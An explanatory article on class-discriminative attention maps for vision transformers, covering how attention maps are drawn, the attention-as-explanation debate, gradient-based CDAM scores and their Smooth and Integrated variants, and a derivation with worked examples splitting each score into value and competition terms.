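# Class-discriminative attention maps: rescaling a transformer's attention by each token's relevance to a classifier

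## What does a transformer's attention map show, and why does it ignore the class?

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares and passing information between them through a mechanism called attention. Near the end, the network assembles a summary of the whole image, giving some squares more weight than others, and predicts the class from that summary. An attention map is a picture of those weights. Researchers use these maps to find out which parts of an image a network relied on, but the maps are limited for this purpose because an image's map is the same for every class. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (Brocki, Binda and Chung, 2023) proposes class-discriminative attention maps (CDAM), which instead score each square by its effect on the network's score for one chosen class.

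### From pixels to class scores

Transformers came from language processing, where they work on sequences of words. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the design to images with as few changes as possible, replacing the words with image patches.

Brocki and colleagues use a small model, ViT-S/8, for their main experiments. It divides an image into patches of 8 by 8 pixels, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 28 rows of 28 patches, 784 in all. Each patch holds 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 colour values. A linear projection, which is multiplication by a learned matrix, turns these into a vector of 384 numbers called the patch's token. To each token the model adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks where the patch was in the image. The model also puts one extra token in the sequence, the [CLS] token (short for "classification"), which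 corresponds to no patch. This token starts out the same for every image, and its role is to collect information from the other tokens for the classifier to use.

The 785 tokens then pass through twelve blocks with the same structure. Each block first applies self-attention, which moves information between tokens, and then a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. Before each of these steps, layer normalisation shifts and rescales a token's components to a standard mean and spread. After each step, a residual connection adds the step's output to its input, so each block modifies a token's earlier contents instead of replacing them.

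Self-attention makes three vectors from each token, again by learned projections: a query, a key and a value. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the query as a question, the key as a measure of the token's relevance to that question, and the value as the information sent in reply. To update a token, the model compares its query with the keys of all 785 tokens, turns the results into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values. ViT-S/8 does this in six parallel attention heads, each with its own projections and vectors of 384 / 6 = 64 numbers. A last projection combines the six results into one vector of 384 numbers, which the residual connection adds to the token.

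After the twelfth block only the [CLS] token matters for the classification. The classifier head (no relation of the attention heads) takes its final state, $y$, and produces one score per class, the logit. With a linear head the logit of class $c$ is

$$f_c = w_c \cdot y + b_c,$$

where $w_c$ is a vector of learned weights for that class and $b_c$ a constant. ImageNet, the photograph collection on which most of this work rests, has 1,000 classes in its usual form, so the head returns 1,000 logits, and a softmax function converts them into probabilities.

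### Drawing the map

The same softmax function produces the attention weights. For the [CLS] token in a given head, the weight on token $i$ is

$$A_i = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{q_{\mathrm{CLS}} \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad s_i = \frac{q_{\mathrm{CLS}} \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Here $q_{\mathrm{CLS}}$ is the query of the [CLS] token, $k_i$ is the key of token $i$, and $d$ is the dimension of these vectors, which is 64 in ViT-S/8. The attention score before softmax is $s_i$. Softmax makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to 1, so one token's weight can rise only if others fall. For example, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first score rose to 3, the weights would become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The second and third tokens would lose weight even though their scores stayed the same.

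Every token has a row of attention weights in every head and every block. For one photograph, ViT-S/8 computes about 44 million weights, but the usual map shows fewer than a thousand values. These come from the [CLS] row of the twelfth and last block, which is the only row in that block that can affect a logit, because the classifier head uses only the final [CLS] state. In earlier blocks every row matters, but indirectly, because later blocks mix the results again. To make the map, one drops the weight that [CLS] gives to itself and arranges the remaining 784 weights in a 28 by 28 grid over the photograph. Brocki and colleagues average the six heads, while Dallain and colleagues take the largest value across heads at each position.

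A high weight in the attention map means that the model drew heavily on the vector at that position, not necessarily on the pixels underneath. By the time a patch token reaches the last block, it has taken in information from the rest of the image eleven times. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) treats this mixing as a major limitation of raw attention maps, and methods such as attention rollout try to undo it by multiplying the attention matrices of all layers.

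### One map for a thousand classes

One photograph in Brocki and colleagues' work contains a tench (a freshwater fish) and a golden retriever. A map used to explain why the logit for "tench" is high should highlight the fish, and one for "golden retriever" should highlight the dog, but the attention map is the same for both classes.

The attention map ignores the class because the formula for $A_i$ contains the tokens and the learned projections that make queries and keys, but not the class $c$. The class enters only afterwards, through $w_c$ and $b_c$. In the ImageNet experiments, Brocki and colleagues froze the transformer and trained only a linear head on top, which reached an accuracy of 77.0 percent. Replacing that head with one trained for a different set of classes would leave the attention map of any photograph exactly the same.

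Fine-tuning, in which training on the new task also adjusts the transformer, only slightly reduces this limitation. Brocki and colleagues say that attention maps are not class-discriminative "before fine-tuning", and fine-tuning can shift attention towards whatever the new task requires. But the tuned model still computes one [CLS] row per head for each image, so it has one map for all its classes. On 1,000 photographs with several objects, Brocki and colleagues measured how much worse a map performs when it explains the wrong one of two objects present. For attention maps the difference was 0 by definition, because both objects have the same map.

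The restriction comes from having a single [CLS] token, and a different architecture can lift it. Hanna and Borth (2025), in *Know Your Attention Maps*, gave a vision transformer one [CLS] token per class, each with its own query and therefore its own map. Without a training scheme that randomly masked tokens of absent classes, the maps tended to have the right shapes but the wrong class labels. The approach requires training a new model, so it doesn't help explain an existing one.

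### Why people keep the maps

Much of the case for still using attention maps comes from DINO, a training method that Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) described in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. A student network receives large and small crops of a photograph and learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network, which receives only the large crops. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's past parameters. Although this training uses no labels, the last-layer [CLS] maps outline objects, and different heads often highlight different objects or parts.

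Caron and colleagues measured how closely the attention maps match objects. They kept the patches that together held 60 percent of the attention and compared the resulting mask with hand-drawn object masks from PASCAL VOC12, a standard collection. They scored each match with the Jaccard index, the area that two masks share divided by the area that they jointly cover. ViT-S/8 scored 44.7 percent after DINO training and 23.7 percent after ordinary training with labels, barely above the 21.8 percent of a random baseline. These figures are for each model's best attention head, which raises both scores, and even 44.7 percent is far from a close match, but the gap between the two kinds of training is still large.

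Other training methods can also produce such maps. *Teaching Matters* (2022) repeated the comparison on another set of masks and found that MoCo, MAE and BEiT, which also train without class labels, can match DINO. The later layers of models trained with labels did much worse, as did those of CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. *ViTAMINS* (2026) also shows last-layer maps that separate foreground from background, but without DINO's particular training techniques. Dallain and colleagues use DINO maps because they resemble human gaze. The researchers reveal an image to a classifier piece by piece, starting where attention is highest, and preserve most of the classifier's full-image accuracy.

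The attention maps of models trained without labels have sharp outlines and little noise, and they take almost no extra computation because the model already computes the attention weights. But for the photograph of the fish and the dog, a map that outlines both animals well doesn't show which animal raised which logit.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Even when an image holds a single object, a large attention weight need not mean a large influence. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) considers two tokens with values $v_1$ and $v_2$. Moving an amount $\delta$ of weight from the second to the first changes the output by $\delta(v_1 - v_2)$. If the two values are equal, the output stays the same, however much the map changes. Influence depends on the weights, the values, and what the rest of the network does with the weighted sum.

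In 2019, researchers who worked on text began to dispute how much this matters in practice. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should yield a different prediction. They found little of either in recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. The rank correlation between attention and a gradient measure of importance was 0.37 on film reviews, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and about 0.1 on one set of newsgroup posts. In one negative review, the attention fell on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed a second set of weights that put it on "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01. Agreement was much higher, about 0.65 on the film reviews, when they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that handles each word separately.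 This suggests that mixing information between words is part of the problem, and a vision transformer mixes information between its tokens in every block.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention correctly ranks the importance of the inputs to the attention layer itself, regardless of any earlier processing. They set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest, and checked whether the decision changed. In a network that attends to sentences, removing the most attended sentence left the decision unchanged in over 84 percent of the texts in each of four datasets, perhaps because several sentences carried the same signal. When they removed items one after another, following the order of attention changed decisions sooner than a random order but often later than an order based on gradients. Ranking items by the product of gradient and attention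 often did slightly better still. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights by hand, one text at a time, without producing a trained model that attends in the alternative way. They also argued that attention offers one possible explanation, while Jain and Wallace had required it to be the only one. They then trained a simple network that processes each word separately and gave it preset attention weights. On film reviews, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) was 0.905 with weights from a normally trained model, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently while making the same predictions. Trained attention therefore contains information about which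 words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that misleading alternatives exist for some tasks. They concluded that attention's value as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which reflects what the model did.

None of the three papers tested a vision transformer, and the question is still open seven years later. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the debate and conclude that attention is a partial signal, useful for forming hypotheses, but that only intervening in the model can show which patterns drive its behaviour. For images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) similarly describes the last-layer [CLS] map as a partial view of how information flows, and not necessarily a measure of importance.

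### What a gradient is

Both the critics of attention and the makers of class-specific maps rely on gradients. An activation is any number that the network computes between the pixels and the scores. The gradient of a logit $f_c$ with respect to an activation $x$, written $\partial f_c / \partial x$, is the rate at which the logit changes as $x$ changes while the other activations at that stage stay fixed. If the gradient is 3, raising $x$ by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03; if it is −3, the logit falls by about 0.03. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients of one logit with respect to all activations. The rate holds only for small changes, and Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, warn that it measures local sensitivity, not necessarily causal contribution. Unlike an attention weight, a gradient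 is always specific to a class. In the photograph of the fish and the dog, the same component of the same token can have a positive gradient for "tench" and a negative one for "golden retriever".

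## How is a class-discriminative attention map computed?

CDAM gives each patch token a score for one chosen class. The score combines the token's components, as they enter the last attention layer, with the gradient of that class's logit with respect to those components. Only the gradient depends on the class, so each class has its own map.

Lennart Brocki and Neo Christopher Chung of the University of Warsaw posted the first version of their paper online on 4 December 2023. Jakub Binda joined them as an author for the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in October 2024. The official code repository, *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps (CDAM)*, contains a notebook for running the method and a classifier head trained on ImageNet.

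### The procedure

The photograph first passes through the network as usual. In ViT-S/8, eleven blocks process its 785 tokens, and the twelfth begins by applying layer normalisation to them. This produces a table $T$ with 785 rows, one per token, and 384 columns. The program saves $T$ and continues the forward pass through the attention layer and the rest of the block to the classifier head, which returns the logits.

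The user then picks a class $c$. A backward pass from its logit $f_c$ to $T$ produces a second table of the same size, which holds the gradient $\partial f_c / \partial T_{ij}$ for component $j$ of token $i$. The CDAM score of token $i$ for class $c$ is

$$S_{i,c} = \sum_{j=1}^{384} T_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial T_{ij}}.$$

This gives 785 scores. Dropping the one for [CLS] leaves 784, which fill the same 28 by 28 grid as an attention map. In pseudocode:

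```
x = tokens of the image              # 785 × 384; row 0 is [CLS]
for b = 1 to 11:
    x = block[b](x)

# block 12 (each layer_norm has its own learned scale and shift)
T = layer_norm(x)                    # keep this table
z = x + attention(T)
z = z + two_layer_network(layer_norm(z))

y = layer_norm(z[0])                 # final state of [CLS]
f = classifier_head(y)               # one logit per class

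G = gradient of f[c] with respect to T     # 785 × 384
S = row sums of T * G                      # 785 scores
map = reshape(S[1 to 784], 28, 28)
```

Suppose a token had three components instead of 384, with values of 2, −1 and 0.5. If the gradient of the "tench" logit were 0.3, −0.4 and 0.2, the token's score for "tench" would be 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.1. If the gradient of the "golden retriever" logit were −0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, its score for that class would be −0.4 − 0.1 + 0.3 = −0.2. The multiplication matters for the second component, which adds to the "tench" score because its gradient and activation are both negative.

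The score is the rate at which the logit changes as all of the token's components grow by the same percentage. If every component of the example token grew by 1 percent, the "tench" logit would rise by about 0.011, which is 1 percent of the token's score of 1.1.

The attention weights enter the formula implicitly, through the gradient, because a patch token in the twelfth block can affect the [CLS] token only through the attention layer. The map doesn't need to be averaged over the six attention heads, because the table $T$ feeds all of them and its gradient already adds up their effects on the logit.

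The method needs no retraining, and mapping a second class in the same photograph requires only another backward pass through the head and the last block. It also works for other vision transformers with a [CLS] token, but the grid changes with the patch size. For example, patches of 16 by 16 pixels give a coarser map of 14 by 14 scores. Some models add tokens that correspond to no patch, and the program has to drop these along with [CLS]. Brocki and colleagues applied CDAM to a version of DINOv2, a successor to DINO, that has such extra tokens, called registers.

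### Why the tokens come from the last attention layer's input

The patch tokens output by the twelfth and final block can't be used to compute the map, because the classifier head takes only [CLS]. The gradient of every logit with respect to those patch tokens is therefore 0, as is any score that multiplies by it. MMPretrain's *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*, a guide for users of an image classification library, warns against using the last block's output for this reason. Cheng (2025) points out that feeding only the class token to the classifier also leaves the other tokens of the last layer untrained.

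The input of the last attention layer is the latest point at which the patch tokens can still influence a logit. One could also trace the gradient further back, to the tenth block, the first block or the pixels. Brocki and colleagues stop at the last attention layer because the tokens there represent high-level features, and they suggest that this is why the map responds to the choice of class. They note that Grad-CAM, a similar method for convolutional networks, also works on late features and is sensitive to the class.

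Because the calculation stops there, the map explains only how the last block and the classifier head use the tokens. As with an attention map, a token with a high score has already taken in information from other patches, and the calculation doesn't trace that information back to those patches.

### Why the tokens are normalised

One could compute the score from the tokens before layer normalisation (`x` in the pseudocode) or after it (`T`), which is the form the attention layer receives. Brocki and colleagues found that the normalised tokens gave "far better results". They don't explain why, but a result in *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) suggests a reason.

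Ali and colleagues studied what happens to products of activation and gradient when one carries them backwards through a transformer. For layer normalisation, leaving aside the learned scale and shift, they proved that the sums of these products before and after the step are related by

$$R_{\text{before}} = \left(1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \operatorname{Var}[x]}\right) R_{\text{after}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \operatorname{Var}[x]}\, R_{\text{after}}.$$

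Here $\operatorname{Var}[x]$ is the variance of the token's components, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the variance is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is one millionth, only about one millionth of the sum remains.

CDAM scores computed before layer normalisation collapse because normalisation brings the components of every token to the same spread. A token that is 1 percent larger beforehand looks almost exactly the same afterwards. The score measures how the logit responds when a token is scaled up, so it is close to zero for every patch, whatever the patch contains. A map of these scores would mostly show the influence of $\varepsilon$ and of rounding errors. If the token is scaled after normalisation instead, the change does reach the attention layer.

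Ali and colleagues instead treat the number that layer normalisation divides by as a constant during the backward pass, so the products no longer cancel. CDAM leaves the gradient unchanged and avoids this particular collapse by starting one step later.

### What the score estimates

The score is also an estimate of how much a token contributes to the logit. In a linear system, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out, it makes sense to regard an input's value times its weight as its contribution to the output. In a network that is not linear, the gradient takes the place of the weight. This gives the approximation

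$$f_c(\text{token } i \text{ set to zero}) \approx f_c - S_{i,c}.$$

Brocki and colleagues describe the score as a first-order estimate, which would be exact only if the logit depended linearly on the token. The dependence is nonlinear because the token affects both the attention weights and the values they multiply, the softmax is itself nonlinear, and two more layer normalisations and a two-layer network follow.

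The estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose a logit depended on a single activation $x$ as $x^2$. At $x = 3$ the gradient is 6, so the estimate is 3 × 6 = 18, twice the true difference of 9 between $x = 3$ and $x = 0$. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example where the estimate is too low, using a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the estimate is 0, even though the activation has raised the output by 1. Similarly, a token could get a low score if its evidence has already raised the logit as far as it can.

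One can check the estimate by removing tokens and recording how the output changes. Brocki and colleagues did this in an earlier version of their paper and called the results token ablation maps. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the ablation results and the CDAM scores largely agreed on which tokens counted for or against the predicted class. This supports interpreting a score's sign more than its exact size. The researchers caution that the ablation maps are not ground truth either.

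The scores in one map do not add up to the class's logit either. Ali and colleagues show that attention layers and layer normalisation both prevent products of activation and gradient from adding up in this way. For example, a token with a score of 2 does not account for a fifth of a logit of 10.

### Reading the signs and colours

A token's score is positive if the token is evidence for the class and negative if it is evidence against it. An attention map can't show evidence against a class because softmax makes every weight positive. Brocki and colleagues colour positive scores orange and negative scores blue. They find that in photographs with several objects, the object of the chosen class tends to have positive scores, while objects of clearly different classes tend to have negative ones.

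The sign of a token's score refers to the class's logit. A higher logit does not always mean a higher probability, because the probability depends on the logits of all classes. If a token raised the "tench" logit by 1 and every other logit by 2, its score for "tench" would be positive, but it would make "tench" less probable. To find out why the network preferred one class to another, one would have to compare their maps or compute a single map for the difference between their logits.

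The colours make such comparisons difficult because Brocki and colleagues scale each heat map separately, so the deepest orange marks the largest score in that map. If the largest score is 0.5 in one map and 0.01 in another, the same shade represents scores that differ by a factor of 50. A class for which the photograph offers hardly any evidence can therefore have a map as vivid as that of the predicted class. Comparisons between photographs have the same problem. Drawing the maps on a shared scale or printing the scores solves it in both cases.

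A few extreme scores can also make the rest of a map look neutral. Smilkov and colleagues found that some of their pixel gradient maps came out almost entirely black for this reason, so they capped the values at the 99th percentile. In a map of 784 token scores, the same cap would affect about eight tokens.

### Smooth CDAM and Integrated CDAM

The "vanilla" score relies on the gradient at one point, and that gradient may be unrepresentative. Two older methods for pixels reduce this risk by averaging gradients over many altered copies of an image. SmoothGrad adds random noise to each copy, while integrated gradients uses copies that change gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, to the original. Brocki and colleagues adapted both methods to CDAM by altering the tokens of the last block instead of the image.

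Smooth CDAM makes $n$ noisy copies of the token table, computes a CDAM for each and takes the average:

$$S^{\text{smooth}}_{i,c} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_j T^{(k)}_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f_c(T^{(k)})}{\partial T^{(k)}_{ij}}, \qquad T^{(k)} = T + \text{noise}.$$

The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ that Brocki and colleagues chose for its performance on 200 validation images. They set $n$ to 50, beyond which Smilkov and colleagues had found little visible change in their own pixel maps. The argument for adding noise is that a gradient can fluctuate sharply between almost identical inputs, so an average over nearby inputs is more meaningful than the value at one point.

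Integrated CDAM replaces the noise with a straight path from a baseline to the actual tokens. The baseline is a vector of zeros for every token, so the path consists of shrunken copies of $T$:

$$S^{\text{int}}_{i,c} = \sum_j T_{ij}\times\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left.\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial T_{ij}}\right|_{\frac{k}{n}T}.$$

With $n = 50$, the program takes the gradient at 2 percent of the tokens' full size, at 4 percent, and so on up to 100 percent. It averages the 50 gradients and multiplies the average by the full tokens. This corrects both earlier examples, apart from a small error from using a finite number of steps. For $x^2$, the average gradient between 0 and 3 is 3, and 3 × 3 gives the correct difference of 9. For the function that goes flat, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 gives the correct difference of 1.

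The shrinking has to happen after layer normalisation. If it happened before, layer normalisation would restore a token at 2 percent of its size to almost exactly its usual form, so the normalised tokens would barely change along the path. Brocki and colleagues describe the altered tokens as those that enter the final block, which could also mean the tokens before normalisation.

The path gives Integrated CDAM a property that plain CDAM lacks. Sundararajan and colleagues call it completeness, which means that the scores of all inputs add up to the output for the actual input minus the output for the baseline. If the inputs are pixels, the scores add up to the network's output for the photograph minus its output for a baseline such as a black image. In Integrated CDAM, the scores of all 785 tokens add up to approximately the actual logit minus the logit that the network would return if its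 last attention layer received only zeros.

That second logit can still depend on the photograph. In the pseudocode, replacing `T` with zeros leaves `x` unchanged, so the residual connection still passes the classifier what [CLS] collected about the photograph in the first eleven blocks. Whatever this information contributes by itself is part of the baseline logit and isn't credited to any patch. The finished map also leaves out the score of [CLS], so the 784 visible scores need not add up even to the difference between the two logits. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, because the scores then account for the whole output, but a table of zeros doesn't guarantee such a baseline.

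Brocki and colleagues say that the other axioms of integrated gradients also hold for Integrated CDAM when applied to tokens. One of these axioms requires two networks that always give the same output for the same input to receive the same scores. This guarantee is weaker for tokens, because two networks can return identical logits for every photograph while representing the photographs differently inside. For example, one network might add a constant vector $b$ to every normalised token and subtract its effect again in the query, key and value projections. The logits and gradients stay the same, but the plain CDAM score of each token changes by $\sum_j b_j\,\partial f_c/\partial T_{ij}$. The scores therefore depend partly on where a network places the zero point of its tokens, which has no counterpart in the photograph.

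Averaging takes less computation here than it does on pixels, because the photograph passes through the first eleven blocks only once and the program repeats only the last block and the head. If a backward pass through a block takes about as long as a forward pass, plain CDAM needs 13 passes through a block, 12 forward and 1 backward. Either variant with 50 copies needs 11 + 50 × 2 = 111, while averaging over 50 altered photographs needs 50 × 24 = 1,200. Because the variants still take several times as long as the plain map, Brocki and colleagues recommend trying plain CDAM first, and using Smooth CDAM when high faithfulness is the only aim.

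## Does the method really multiply attention by relevance?

Brocki and colleagues describe CDAM as an attention map rescaled by each token's relevance to the class. The attention weight $A_i$ enters a CDAM score only implicitly, through the gradient, but a short derivation shows that in a network with one attention head, $A_i$ is a factor of every patch's score. The other factor has two parts. The value term comes from the content that the token passes to [CLS], and the competition term comes from the token's effect on how attention is distributed. The competition term can make a score negative even when the token's content supports the class. Brocki and colleagues leave this term out of their explanation, although their program computes it.

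### The open question

Brocki and colleagues plotted CDAM scores against attention weights for 200 ImageNet photographs. Tokens with zero attention had scores of zero, as they did in all their other experiments. They consider this an advantage because it keeps the CDAM map free of clutter where the attention map is blank.

To explain the pattern, they expanded the formula with the product rule. The attention layer gives [CLS] a weighted sum of values, $\sum_m A_m V_m$, and token $i$ affects both the weights and its own value. The expansion therefore contains one sum for the change in the value, which has $A_i$ as a factor, and one for the changes in the weights, which consists of derivatives $\partial A_m / \partial T_{ij}$ and has no visible $A_i$. Brocki and colleagues reasoned that if zero attention always gives a zero score, everything not proportional to $A_i$ must vanish or cancel.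 They dropped the sum with the derivatives and kept

$$S_{i,c} = A_i\, V_i \cdot u,$$

where $u$ is the gradient of the class logit with respect to the attention layer's output for [CLS].

They say they "don't have a theoretical argument" for dropping that sum. They thought its terms were unlikely to cancel, which left the possibility that the derivatives are all zero. But they would have expected nonzero derivatives, because a token's key affects its attention weight.

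That expectation was right. The derivatives are generally not zero, but each contains $A_i$ as a factor, so the sum is small whenever $A_i$ is small. The observation is therefore no reason to drop it.

### The derivation

The CDAM score of token $i$ measures how fast the logit changes as the token is scaled up, so one can find it by multiplying the token by a factor $\lambda$ and taking the derivative of the logit with respect to $\lambda$ at $\lambda = 1$.

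Suppose that the layer has one head and that its query, key and value projections have no biases (added constants). Multiplying a patch token by $\lambda$ then multiplies its value $V_i$ by $\lambda$. It also multiplies the attention score before softmax, $s_i$, by $\lambda$, because the token's key grows while the query of [CLS] stays the same. With $z = \sum_m A_m V_m$ for the output that [CLS] receives, the chain rule gives

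$$S_{i,c} = u \cdot \left( A_i V_i + s_i \sum_m \frac{\partial A_m}{\partial s_i} V_m \right).$$

Softmax determines the derivatives. As $s_i$ rises, the token's own weight rises at the rate $A_i(1 - A_i)$, and every other weight $A_m$ falls at the rate $A_i A_m$. Hence

$$\sum_m \frac{\partial A_m}{\partial s_i} V_m = A_i V_i - A_i \sum_m A_m V_m = A_i (V_i - z).$$

Putting this into the formula for the score gives

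$$S_{i,c} = \underbrace{A_i\, V_i \cdot u}_{\text{value term}} + \underbrace{A_i\, s_i\, (V_i - z) \cdot u}_{\text{competition term}} = A_i \left[ V_i \cdot u + s_i (V_i - z) \cdot u \right].$$

The product $V_i \cdot u$ measures how strongly the token's content supports the class. If only a linear classifier head followed the attention layer, $u$ would be the class's weight vector $w_c$, and the support would measure how well the content matches those weights. The product $z \cdot u$ is the average support across all tokens, weighted by attention.

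The competition term compares a token's support with this average. If $s_i$ is positive, enlarging the token shifts attention from the other tokens to it. This raises the logit if the token supports the class more than average and lowers it if less. If $s_i$ is negative, enlarging the token makes $s_i$ more negative and shifts attention to the others, so the effect on the logit is reversed.

The answer to the open question was available before CDAM. In an appendix to a 2022 paper that Brocki and colleagues cite, Ali and colleagues derived the gradient of an attention head, and the attention weight multiplies both parts of it. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) found the same structure in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, while studying how transformers learn. They showed that the gradient of the training loss with respect to an attention score is the attention weight times the difference between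 a token's compatibility with the error signal and the weighted average of that compatibility. CDAM takes the gradient of a class logit instead of the loss, but the softmax algebra is the same.

Softmax never returns a weight of exactly zero, so the zeros in Brocki and colleagues' plots are very small numbers. The factor $s_i$ doesn't change the pattern. If a token's attention score drops from −5 to −10 while the others stay the same, $s_i$ doubles in size, but the weight shrinks about 150-fold.

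The competition term vanishes in special cases, such as when $s_i$ is zero or when the token's support equals the average. *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026), a paper on very deep diffusion transformers, proves that no gradient passes through the attention scores if all value vectors are the same. Gradients can still pass through the values, so only the value term would remain. But the values probably differ in a photograph with several objects.

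### A worked example

This example uses an image with three patches, which show a cat, a dog and a wall, and ignores the attention that [CLS] gives to itself. The attention scores before softmax are 2, 1.5 and −1, which gives weights of 0.604, 0.366 and 0.030. The patches' support for "cat" is 2, −1 and 0.1, and their support for "dog" is −1, 2 and 0.1. Weighted by attention, the average support is 0.844 for "cat" and 0.132 for "dog".

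For the cat patch and the class "cat", the formula gives 0.604 × [2 + 2 × (2 − 0.844)] = 2.60. The other scores follow in the same way (figures are rounded):

| Class | Patch | Attention | Support | Value term | Competition term | CDAM score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "cat" | cat | 0.604 | 2 | 1.21 | 1.40 | 2.60 |
| "cat" | dog | 0.366 | −1 | −0.37 | −1.01 | −1.38 |
| "cat" | wall | 0.030 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.03 |
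| "dog" | cat | 0.604 | −1 | −0.60 | −1.37 | −1.97 |
| "dog" | dog | 0.366 | 2 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 1.76 |
| "dog" | wall | 0.030 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

The competition term is larger than the value term for both animals and both classes. The formula that Brocki and colleagues kept would, by itself, give the cat patch a score of 1.21 for "cat", less than half of what the program would return.

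The wall shows why low attention leads to a low score. Raising the wall's attention score by 0.01 would raise its weight by only 0.0003 and slightly lower the weights of the two animals. The same increase for the cat patch would raise its weight by 0.0024. A token with little attention contributes little content, and a small change in its attention score hardly affects the other tokens' weights.

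### What changes compared with plain attention

In the table, the CDAM scores of the cat and dog patches change sign when the class changes, while the attention weights stay the same. The sign comes entirely from the bracket that multiplies $A_i$.

The ranking changes too. Attention ranks the patches cat, dog, wall, while CDAM for "cat" ranks them cat, wall, dog, because the heavily attended dog counts against the class and the wall has almost no effect. For "dog" the order is dog, wall, cat. In an earlier version of their paper, Brocki and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between CDAM scores and attention weights across 1,000 photographs. They suggest that most of this gap comes from the signs of the CDAM scores. $A_i$ can still be a factor of every score despite the low correlation, because the other factor varies from token to token and can be negative.

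CDAM maps also look sparser. In the same earlier version, an average of 84 percent of the patches in a photograph had a CDAM score below 5 percent of the map's maximum, compared with 54 percent for attention. Part of this difference comes from counting every negative score as below the threshold, however large it is. In the worked example, the count for "cat" rises from one patch in three to two in three, but the additional patch is the dog, whose score of −1.38 would appear as a strong blue. Some of the sparsity is real, because the bracket can be close to zero for a token with high attention, so CDAM can blank out areas that attention highlights. The reverse is much harder, because a token with almost no attention would need a very large bracket to stand out.

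### Why a negative score is not always counter-evidence

Brocki and colleagues interpret a negative score as evidence against the class. This is correct for the dog patch and the class "cat", because both terms are negative. But the two terms can have opposite signs.

Suppose that the image contains no dog, and that the second patch shows the cat's paw while the first shows its face. The attention scores stay at 2, 1.5 and −1, and the support for "cat" is now 2 for the face, 0.3 for the paw and 0.1 for the wall. The paw's content favours "cat", but only weakly compared with the average of 1.32. Its score is

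$$0.366 \times [0.3 + 1.5 \times (0.3 - 1.32)] = 0.11 - 0.56 = -0.45.$$

The map would colour the paw blue. This happens because the paw takes attention away from the face, which is much better evidence. When the average support and the attention score are both positive, a token gets a negative score if

$$V_i \cdot u < \frac{s_i}{1 + s_i}\, z \cdot u.$$

A token with an attention score of 1.5 needs more than 60 percent of the average support to score above zero, and a token with an attention score of 4 needs more than 80 percent. So a supportive token is more likely to turn blue if it has a high attention score.

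Whether the negative score is misleading depends on the question. Suppose for simplicity that the logit rises and falls exactly with $z \cdot u$. Removing the paw completely would shift its attention mostly to the face and raise the logit by 0.59. Erasing the paw's content but leaving its attention weight unchanged would lower the logit by 0.11. The negative score correctly predicts the effect of removing the token, but it would be wrong to conclude that the paw's content is evidence against the cat class.

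Brocki and colleagues' token ablation test can't distinguish between these meanings of a negative score, because they removed whole tokens before the first block, which also leaves more attention for the remaining tokens. The ablation results agree with the signs of CDAM scores, which supports the view that a token with a negative score lowers the logit overall, but doesn't show that the token's content is evidence against the class.

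One of their own examples can be interpreted both ways. In a map for the concept "African elephant", which they defined by sample photographs instead of a classifier, parts of an elephant's trunk had negative scores. The same parts had positive scores for "zebra", and Brocki and colleagues suggest that the model mistook the trunk's wrinkles for stripes. They may well be right, but the negative elephant scores could also mean that the wrinkled patches were weaker evidence for an elephant than other parts of the animal and took attention away from those other parts.

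Positive scores can also mislead. In the image of the cat and the dog, suppose the wall's support for "cat" were −0.1 instead of 0.1. Its score would still be positive, at 0.025. Because the wall's attention score is −1, enlarging its token reduces the attention it receives, and most of that attention goes to the cat patch. Patches with negative attention scores usually have small weights, so these misleading patches will often be faint.

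One can separate the two effects by computing the map a second time with the attention weights held constant in the backward pass. This gives the value term alone, and subtracting it from the full score leaves the competition term. If a patch is blue in the full map but has a positive value term, its content supports the class.

### What biases change

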